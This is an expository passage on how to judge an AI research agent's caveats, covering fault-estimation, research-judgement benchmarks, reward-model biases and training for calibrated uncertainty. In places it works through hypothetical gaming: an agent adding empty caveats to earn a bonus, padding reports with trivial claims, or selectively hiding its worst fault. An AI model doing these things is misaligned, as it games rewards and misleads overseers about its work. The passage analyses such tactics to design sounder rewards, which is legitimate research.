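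**The reviewer should list the faults before reading the agent's caveats**, because reviewers, especially models, tend to repeat limitations they have already read. Suppose the agent admits that B uses more memory and that it tested only English text, while the reviewer's list has the English text and the unequal tuning. The agent has made the kind of selective admission described earlier, because it left out the fault that matters most. If the agent had included the tuning caveat, finding the same fault independently would be good evidence that the caveat is true. "Results may vary" is too vague to confirm or contradict this way.

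The overlap between the lists gives a rough idea of how many faults both sides missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Likewise, suppose the agent admits 6 faults and the reviewer finds 10, with 3 on both lists. The reviewer found half of the agent's faults. If that is also the share of all faults that the reviewer finds, the total is

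6 × 10 / 3 = 20

The two lists contain 13 different faults, so about 7 remain. The estimate assumes that the lists are independent. If both sides find the obvious faults and miss the subtle ones, the estimate is too low. If the agent deliberately hides what the reviewer is likely to find, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high.

Some of the faults a reviewer reports may also be imaginary, especially if the reviewer is a program. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026), people confirmed only 19 of the 312 safety failures that automated checks had flagged.

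### Which of the tests have evidence behind them?

Nobody appears to have measured how often any of these six tests gives the right result for caveats in an AI's argument, though some tests have better indirect support than others.

Asking the model the same question again is the test with the most evidence behind it. On factual questions, disagreement among a model's repeated answers predicts its errors fairly well. But those experiments mostly used short answers, and a model that contradicts itself about a date may still repeat the same list of limitations every time. Comparing the faults a model admits with known faults also works in experiments. Ozer and Nti, for example, planted a contradictory software test and recorded which agents told the user about it. But an ordinary judge, unlike these researchers, doesn't know in advance what to look for.

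The case for asking for a probability rests partly on mathematics, since the Brier score provably rewards honest forecasts, and partly on data from human forecasters. This evidence doesn't settle whether asking for a probability gets a more informative answer from an AI about its own research. Models' numerical confidence has a mixed record even on simple questions.

A judge can attach a caveat to an unrelated claim, delete the caveat, or ask what the AI would do differently because of it. These proposed tests rest only on reasoning about what it means for a caveat to have no content or make no difference. They could fail in practice if, for example, readers can't agree on what a report would support without a given sentence.

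A direct trial would be fairly simple. Researchers could have agents run a few hundred comparisons, secretly introduce a known fault, such as unequal tuning, into half of the comparisons, and collect the reports. Some judges would read the reports as usual, and others would apply one of the tests to each caveat. The researchers could then see which group better identified the faulty comparisons. They would need several kinds of fault, because a judge who learned that the fault was always tuning could soon find it without the test.

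### Can models judge whether an idea is testable?

Testing every caveat this way would take a person a long time, so judges will want models to do some of it. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied a closely related skill, saying in advance what result would prove a research idea wrong.

They gave four models 200 groups of four related machine-learning papers. For each group, a model had to propose one small experiment and fill in six fields:

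1. the gap or disagreement in the papers;
2. a hypothesis;
3. the smallest test that could settle it;
4. the measurement that would decide the matter;
5. the result that would support the hypothesis;
6. the result that would refute it.

Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the proposals in 1,200 pairs, judging each pair in both orders. It was not told which model had written each proposal.

The papers in one group disagreed about how models should answer questions about long documents. One paper credited a method in which the model retrieves relevant passages and then reasons about them, while another suggested that retrieving more text was enough. To compare the rival methods fairly, the winning proposal gave them the same amount of retrieved text. It also stated which result would refute its hypothesis, which the losing proposal did not do.

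In another case, two proposals had nearly the same hypothesis. One would have measured success with a broad average that could rise for many reasons, and the other with a measurement that isolated the supposed cause. The judge and most of the human readers preferred the second. A judge who asks for a threshold should watch for the first proposal's weakness. "I will withdraw the claim if the overall score falls" is precise, but the overall score may have little to do with the objection.

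To test how well the judge detected defects, Wang and colleagues damaged single fields in 20 proposals. When the refuting result had an obvious defect, the judge preferred the undamaged proposal in all 40 comparisons. When the defect was subtler and more natural, it did so in about 54%. For subtle damage to the deciding measurement, the figure was about 78%. Harmless rewording of the same fields produced a tie every time, so the judge was reacting to the defects rather than to a change of style.

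Those results suggest that a model could catch a crudely empty caveat but would miss many carefully written ones. Another comparison is harder to interpret. The judge did not systematically prefer a proposal that stated what result would refute it to an otherwise identical one that left this out. The researchers take this to mean that stating a refuting result makes a proposal easier to check without making it look better, which is reassuring if the fear is that an agent could win by filling in a form. But the judge had been instructed to prefer clear refuting results. A judge that penalises a bad commitment but overlooks a missing one would be a poor check on an agent that leaves out its worst fault.

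The same instructions told the judge to penalise proposals that "would fit many unrelated paper groups", which is close to testing a caveat by attaching it to an unrelated claim. The study did not measure the effect of that instruction.

In 250 of the 1,200 pairs, the model gave a different verdict when the order changed or called at least one tie. Wang and colleagues left these pairs out of the main ranking. They also asked three computer-science undergraduates to judge a sample. Among 60 pairs where the model's verdict was stable, the students reached a clear majority in 39, and that majority agreed with the model in 34. But the students often disagreed with one another. Their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

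Nobody ran the proposed experiments, so a high-ranking proposal may still test a bad idea. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can recognise an unsound method before anyone spends time and computing power on it. It uses 1,099 proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, with the original reviewers' soundness scores as the standard.

### Can models judge which research is better?

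To decide whether a caveat matters, a judge has to know the subject well enough to see, for example, that unequal tuning can ruin a comparison and that slightly higher memory use usually can't. Recognising that a caveat is testable isn't enough. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured a broad version of this judgment by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

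Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Each researcher worked alone at first, then discussed disagreements with a partner and revised the scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and scored the proposals at least two points apart. Researchers who had not taken part in that discussion agreed with these preferences about 77% of the time.

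The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time. The others scored about 41% or higher. With only 92 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the other models' results were hard to distinguish from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

Two of the models' habits would also affect their judgment of caveats. Swapping the order of the proposals moved some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to the question that had prompted a proposal, despite instructions not to. When both proposals answered the same question, that question seemed to drive 42% of decisions. Hiding the question raised the models' agreement with the researchers by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs. Someone using a model to assess caveats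 could take similar precautions by presenting the caveats in more than one order and removing the agent's account of why its result is important.

Fable 5 did better with more thinking, rising from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest. It was the only model that improved with effort both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

The benchmark's questions weren't directly about caveats, and people find it difficult to compare research proposals too. The researchers in Baig and colleagues' study agreed only 53% of the time before their discussions. Judging by the recorded discussions, 17% of the disagreements came from one person misreading the proposal and 23% from different expectations, such as how well a technique would work in new settings.

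That low figure led to a concession. In the comments on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, a reader pointed out that the researchers had been able to discuss their judgments, while the models had not. One of the benchmark's creators agreed that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. The concession is specific enough that it would not fit an unrelated benchmark, and it includes replacement wording. The reader then suggested editing the conclusion, but the post still says, without the qualification, that models perform worse than human researchers.

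## What happens when models are trained on their caveats?

A judge who misreads a caveat may draw the wrong conclusion from one report. But if a developer trains a model on that judge's scores, the mistake can affect every report the model writes afterwards.

In the previous section's example, the research agent wrote its tuning caveat eight times as often when the fault existed as when it didn't, so readers could learn a lot from the caveat. Suppose a developer wants to encourage this honesty and adds 0.1 points to the score of every report that states a limitation. The agent can now earn the bonus without checking anything, by adding the caveat to every report. Readers then learn nothing from it. If the developer instead subtracts 0.1 points for each caveat, the agent scores best by never writing one, and readers still can't tell which reports have the fault.

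The score therefore has to depend on whether the caveat was justified. The scoring guide quoted in the first section credits limitations only "when relevant", but a grader may not know which ones are. Suppose a grader gives a point for each limitation it finds relevant, and accepts an invented one 30% of the time. If rejected limitations carry no penalty, each invented one adds 0.3 points on average, so the agent should list as many as it can. If each rejection subtracts a point, an invented limitation lowers the score by 0.4 points on average. But the agent then also has a reason to leave out real limitations that the grader is likely to misunderstand.

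If a test of even-handedness rewards acknowledging the other side, an AI can score well by conceding a weak objection and keeping its conclusion. OpenAI's method of training models to confess their faults avoids part of this problem, because a confession doesn't lower the score for the answer. Someone still has to judge whether the confession is true.

These calculations show what a score rewards, not how far a real model will go to earn it.

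### What developers ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI introduced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which organises the guidance around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which includes a model being truthful about its uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The new Spec also warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval".

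An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec had a rule called "Express uncertainty", which the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists as a guideline in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Guidelines are the weakest rules in the Spec. As Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, context alone can override a guideline, while a user has to explicitly override a stronger "user-level" rule. "Do not lie" was a user-level rule, but someone who asked for a one-word answer might have switched off "Express uncertainty" without meaning to.

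Mowshowitz complains that many of the new Spec's examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. For caveats, a difficult case might be a claim that is probably right but has one untested weakness. He also contrasts the Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. A rule like "Express uncertainty" is easier to check than a model's character because a grader can just look for a hedge, but this also means a model can easily satisfy the rule with an empty hedge.

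Telling a model to express honest doubt doesn't guarantee that it will. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", in a passage quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), and has published tests to measure how well the models follow it. Rewards can also override written instructions, as they did for the critic in Kenton and colleagues' debate experiment.

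### Teaching a reward model to mark down vagueness

One remedy is to correct the reward model before using its scores to train another model. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models often preferred vague answers, and tried to remove this preference along with four others.

They first looked for its source in the training data. A reward model learns from pairs of answers where people preferred one to the other. When only one answer in a pair used a list, people had chosen the one with the list 65.5% of the time. A reward model can learn such a pattern and apply it too widely. Across all five features, a feature's presence had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices but −0.12 with people's.

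The researchers then made new training pairs:

1. They took a pair in which neither answer was vague.
2. GPT-4o rewrote the answer that people had rejected, to make it vague.
3. They added a new pair, in which the answer people had preferred beat the vague rewrite.
4. They retrained the reward model on these pairs, mixed with ordinary comparisons from a website where people rate chatbots.

They did the same for the other features. The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on a general test hardly changed. Almost all the improvement came from two features.

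| Feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery and agreement | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

The improvement for vagueness is large, but GPT-4o wrote both the vague answers used in training and those used in the test. The reward models may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's way of being vague, in which case the improvement would be smaller for other models' answers.

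The new pairs are also one-sided, because the vague answer always loses and is always a rewrite of an answer that people had already rejected. In none of them is a vague but true answer preferred to a precise but false one. A reward model could therefore learn to give lower scores to answers like "B probably helps, but I can't say by how much" even when the agent has no basis for a figure.

A similar correction for length has already gone too far. Developers chose the training data for several newer reward models so that longer answers would not score higher. Fein and colleagues found that some of these models now penalise length and may prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

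### Removing the penalty for doubt

Fein and colleagues had found the opposite problem with admitted doubt, which reward models punished even when the answer was wrong. They corrected this without retraining. Inside a reward model, each answer becomes a long list of numbers, and a final step turns that list into a score. The method, which they call *mechanistic reward shaping*, changes the list just before the final step:

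1. Give the reward model many answers, each in a direct version and a hedged one.
2. Average the lists for each version and subtract one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction *p* that represents hedging.
3. For each new answer with list *h*, remove the part of *h* that lies along *p*:

*h*′ = *h* − α(*p* · *h*)*p*

α controls how much to remove, and α = 1 removes all of it. Suppose for simplicity that each list has only two numbers, the first for hedging and the second for quality, and the score is the second minus the first. A direct answer (0, 5) scores 5, and the same answer with a hedge (3, 5) scores 2. With α = 1, the hedged answer becomes (0, 5), and both score 5. With α = 1.5, it becomes (−1.5, 5) and scores 6.5, so the model now rewards hedging.

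In this example, setting α = 1 stops hedges from affecting the reward model's score. The real result was better than that, because after the correction all five reward models tended to score the direct version higher when they had ranked the right answer above the wrong one, and the hedged version higher when they had not. The direction is an average over many questions, so removing it leaves differences between individual answers, which seem to partly reflect whether the reward model could identify the right answer. Average accuracy on a general test was 70.1% both before and after the correction.

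The researchers also repeated their confidence-label test after a similar correction. A higher figure in the table means a reward model's preference for a confident label depended more on whether it could answer the question.

| Reward model | Uncorrected | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
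| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The correction more than doubled the figure for Skywork-Qwen-8B. At the same strength, it removed most of the useful relation in the two Llama models, which had started out best. A developer therefore has to tune α for each reward model, using questions with known answers.

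The method failed to correct the bias toward agreeing with the user, which matters more for concessions. Fein and colleagues added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that a reward model could otherwise answer. The five models then preferred the answer that agreed with the user between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. Training a model on these scores would still reward it for giving in to the user.

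Neither team went on to train a chatbot with its corrected reward models, so their results show better scoring but not better caveats.

### Scoring stated confidence against what happens

A developer who knows the right answers can directly reward a model for accurately stating how sure it is. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) cites several projects that train models on the Brier score or similar measures.

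The Brier score can't be the whole reward, though. If the reward were only minus the Brier score, a model could do perfectly by giving an answer it knows is wrong and adding that it has 0% confidence in it. A simple solution is to add a point for a right answer:

reward = *o* − (*p* − *o*)²

Here *o* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *p* is the stated confidence. If the real chance of being right is *q*, the average reward is

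*q*² − (*p* − *q*)²

The first term grows with *q*, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The second term penalizes the model for misstating its confidence, and is zero only when *p* equals *q*. A scoring rule that gives honest reports the best average score is called *proper*.

Suppose a model meets equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions. This table compares three habits.

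| Chance of being right | States the real chance | Always says 60% | Always says 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.00 | −0.40 |
| Average | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

The model that always says 60% is perfectly calibrated, but it scores lower than one that separates easy questions from hard ones. Hedging every answer the same way therefore no longer raises a model's score, as it did when every caveat earned 0.1 points.

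This is only true if the model can distinguish hard questions from easy ones. If it can't, 60% is its best estimate for all of them, and reporting that number is honest. The reward pushes a model to use the information it has about its own errors, but it may not have much.

An agent can also cheat by adding trivial claims to its report. If it makes one important claim with a 60% chance of being right, and reports that confidence honestly, it earns 0.36 on average. If it adds four trivial statements that it is certain of, such as the names of the datasets, its average over all five claims rises to 0.87. To prevent this, the developer has to decide which claims count, and that is easy with a set of questions but hard with a report.

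Most readers also see words rather than percentages. Yeh and colleagues convert one into the other by editing answers after the model has written them. Language models first estimate how confident an answer sounds. A formula fitted to answers already marked right or wrong then corrects this estimate:

corrected confidence = σ(*w* × logit(*m*) + *b*)

In this formula, *m* is the average confidence readers would hear in the answer, logit(*m*) is the natural logarithm of *m*/(1 − *m*), and σ turns the result back into a probability. The fit supplies *w* and *b*. If *w* is 0.5 and *b* is −0.5, an answer that sounds 90% sure should sound only 65% sure. The program looks up phrases that convey about that much confidence, and another model rewrites the answer with them.

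Yeh and colleagues report that this improved calibration by up to 58% on the kinds of question used to fit the formula. But as long as *w* is positive, the formula doesn't change which of two answers sounds surer. If the model's original wording didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, the correction alone can't do so. The program can instead start from a different signal, such as how much the model's repeated answers vary, which usually distinguishes them better.

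### Rewarding a model for knowing how well it reports its doubt

Liu and colleagues trained models to hedge faithfully. They also rewarded the models for predicting how faithful an answer would be, which is a form of *metacognition*, or knowledge of one's own thinking.

The training works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question and gives each sentence a confidence score.
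2. The agreement among the answers supplies an estimate of its internal confidence in each sentence.
3. Each answer earns a reward for stating scores close to the internal confidence. Smaller parts of the design reward right answers, confidence that matches the facts, and the correct format.
4. The model predicts what share of the sentences in each answer have scores close to its internal confidence.
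5. If an answer is more faithful than the group's average, the training reinforces it more strongly when that prediction is accurate.

To see how the last step works, let *F* be the real share of faithful sentences and *F̂* the predicted share. The accuracy of the prediction is

*Z* = 1 − (*F̂* − *F*)²

The training multiplies an answer's lead over the group's average faithfulness reward by 1 + *Z*. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and 80% of the sentences are faithful. If the model predicts 70%, *Z* is 0.99 and the lead becomes about 0.40. If it predicts 10%, *Z* is 0.51 and the lead becomes about 0.30. Answers below the average get no boost, so an unfaithful answer can't gain from a good prediction.

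The researchers trained models on 2,000 factual questions and tested them on ten sets, including mathematics. The table compares two models before training, after ordinary reinforcement learning with the same rewards, and after the full method.

| | Faithfulness (0 to 1) | Right answers | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| – ordinary training | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
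| – full method | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| – ordinary training | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| – full method | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

Two small models overtook much larger ones on faithfulness. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, even with prompts designed to improve their hedging. Rewarding good predictions raised faithfulness by 63% over ordinary training for Qwen but by only 9% for Llama.

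On the training questions, the models' stated confidence followed their internal confidence at every level, so they had not simply learned to hedge everything by the same amount. In the original models, the two had matched poorly when internal confidence was low. A separate model then turned the confidence scores into words. Faithfulness stayed at 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen, and people found its hedges more natural and helpful than those from an earlier training method in at least 95% of comparisons.

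The Brier scores here measure how well the model's internal confidence matches the facts, which faithfulness does not measure. After the full method, Llama was right 41% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the score of about 0.24 it could have gotten by assigning 41% to every answer. It reported its internal confidence quite accurately, but that confidence was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. Ordinary training had produced a better Brier score but lower faithfulness. Liu and colleagues accept that the two goals can conflict, and say the choice between them depends on how people will use the model.

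The choice of training questions also had a large effect. In the main experiment, half the questions were those where the model rated the match between its hedging and its confidence highest, and half were those where it rated the match lowest. With randomly chosen questions, Qwen still reached 0.76 for faithfulness, but its share of right answers fell from 55% to 23%. Its Brier score of 0.18 looked good, but it could have scored about the same by giving every answer 23% confidence. A developer who looked only at faithfulness and the Brier score could have missed the drop in accuracy.

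### Giving a less precise answer

A model can also express doubt by giving less detail. If it is confident only of the year, it can answer "1879" rather than "probably 10 March 1879", which leaves unclear whether the day, the month or the year is uncertain. In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) train models to choose the level of detail that their knowledge supports.

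The researchers asked each model 20 times when and where well-known people were born and died, and found the most precise answer that at least 16 of the 20 replies supported. If a model gave several dates for Albert Einstein's birth but nearly all were in 1879, it learned to answer "1879". If the replies agreed on nothing, it learned to answer "I don't know." For other subjects, such as who wrote a book, the researchers tested which level of description a model could recognise among 20 wrong alternatives.

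To measure the results, they needed a score that gave some credit for a vague answer but more for a precise one. A wrong answer scores −1 and no answer scores 0. A right answer scores

log(*U*₀/*U*) / log(*U*₀/*U*₁)

where *U*₀ is the uncertainty before the answer, *U* is what remains after it, and *U*₁ is what remains after the most precise answer possible. For dates, *U*₀ is 1,000 years and *U*₁ is one day.

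| Right answer | Score |
|---|---|
| The century | 0.18 |
| The decade | 0.36 |
| The year | 0.54 |
| The exact day | 1.00 |

Under this score, a correct answer scores less if it is vaguer, so a model should be vague only when a more precise answer is too risky. For example, a model that is certain of the year should name the day only if it is more than 77% sure of it. With a chance *q* of being right about the day, it scores *q* − (1 − *q*) on average, which exceeds the 0.54 it would get for naming only the year when *q* is above 0.77.

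Ellinger and Groh compared the trained models with a simpler rule that cuts every answer to the same level of detail, such as the year. They chose the best level for each model after seeing the results, which gave the rule an advantage. The table shows the average scores, multiplied by 100.

| | Dates: untrained | Dates: one level | Dates: trained | Places: untrained | Places: one level | Places: trained |
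|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −73.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 | −34.1 | −7.8 | 9.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −23.8 | 15.0 | 29.6 | −12.0 | −4.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.0 | 29.3 | 37.5 | −19.3 | −7.8 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −2.6 | 29.9 | 15.5 | 19.2 | 19.2 | 16.5 |

Cutting every answer to the same level is like adding the same hedge to every report. Training worked better than this simple rule for the three smaller models, although the difference was negligible for LFM's dates. For Gemma, the largest model, the rule worked better on both dates and places.

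All four models also did this on new kinds of question, giving a less precise answer more often when their original confidence had been low. The odds of a less precise answer were 11 times as high at low confidence for Qwen on one set of questions, but only 1.3 times as high for LFM on another.

Gemma's results suggest that training can remove honest doubt. On unfamiliar kinds of question, its share of right answers rose by 11 points, but the original model won more comparisons under a rule that ranks right answers first, "I don't know" second and wrong answers last. In 916 of its 1,103 wins, the original model declined to answer and the trained model answered wrongly. Ellinger and Groh suggest that their threshold may be partly to blame. It requires only 16 matching replies out of 20, so a model learns to answer plainly even when as many as four replies disagree.

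The same ranking rule also shows how easily a score can favour near-empty answers. Generic replies, such as "an author" to a question about who wrote a particular book, were hardly ever wrong but told the reader almost nothing. They still won more often than they lost against every model, trained or untrained.

### Caveats without an answer key

Dates and places have natural levels of precision, and someone can look them up. Neither is true of a claim such as "B is the better method". An agent could still weaken "B leads by 4 points" to "B leads by 2 to 6 points" or "B is probably no worse", but a developer would have to decide how much credit each version should get and run enough experiments to find out which are true.

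Agreement among a model's repeated answers can be measured without an answer key, but a model can repeat a falsehood in all 20 replies. Ellinger and Groh's method would then train it to state that falsehood precisely. Liu and colleagues still used known answers to stop accuracy from falling.

For research reports, a developer could create an answer key by planting faults in some experiments. Suppose the agent gains 1 point for reporting a planted fault and loses *k* points for reporting it in an experiment where nobody planted it. If the agent thinks there is a chance *q* that the fault is there, it gains by reporting it when

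*q* − *k*(1 − *q*) > 0, or *q* > *k*/(1 + *k*)

With *k* = 1, the agent should write a caveat when it is more than 50% sure the fault is real. For a fault as serious as unequal tuning, the developer may want a caveat even when the chance is only 20%, and can set *k* to 0.25. Unlike a bonus for every caveat, this reward gives the agent a reason to investigate before writing one.

The answer key would cover only the faults the developer knew about. If an experiment also had an accidental error in its scoring script, and the agent was the first to notice it, the agent would lose points because its caveat about the error would count as a false alarm.
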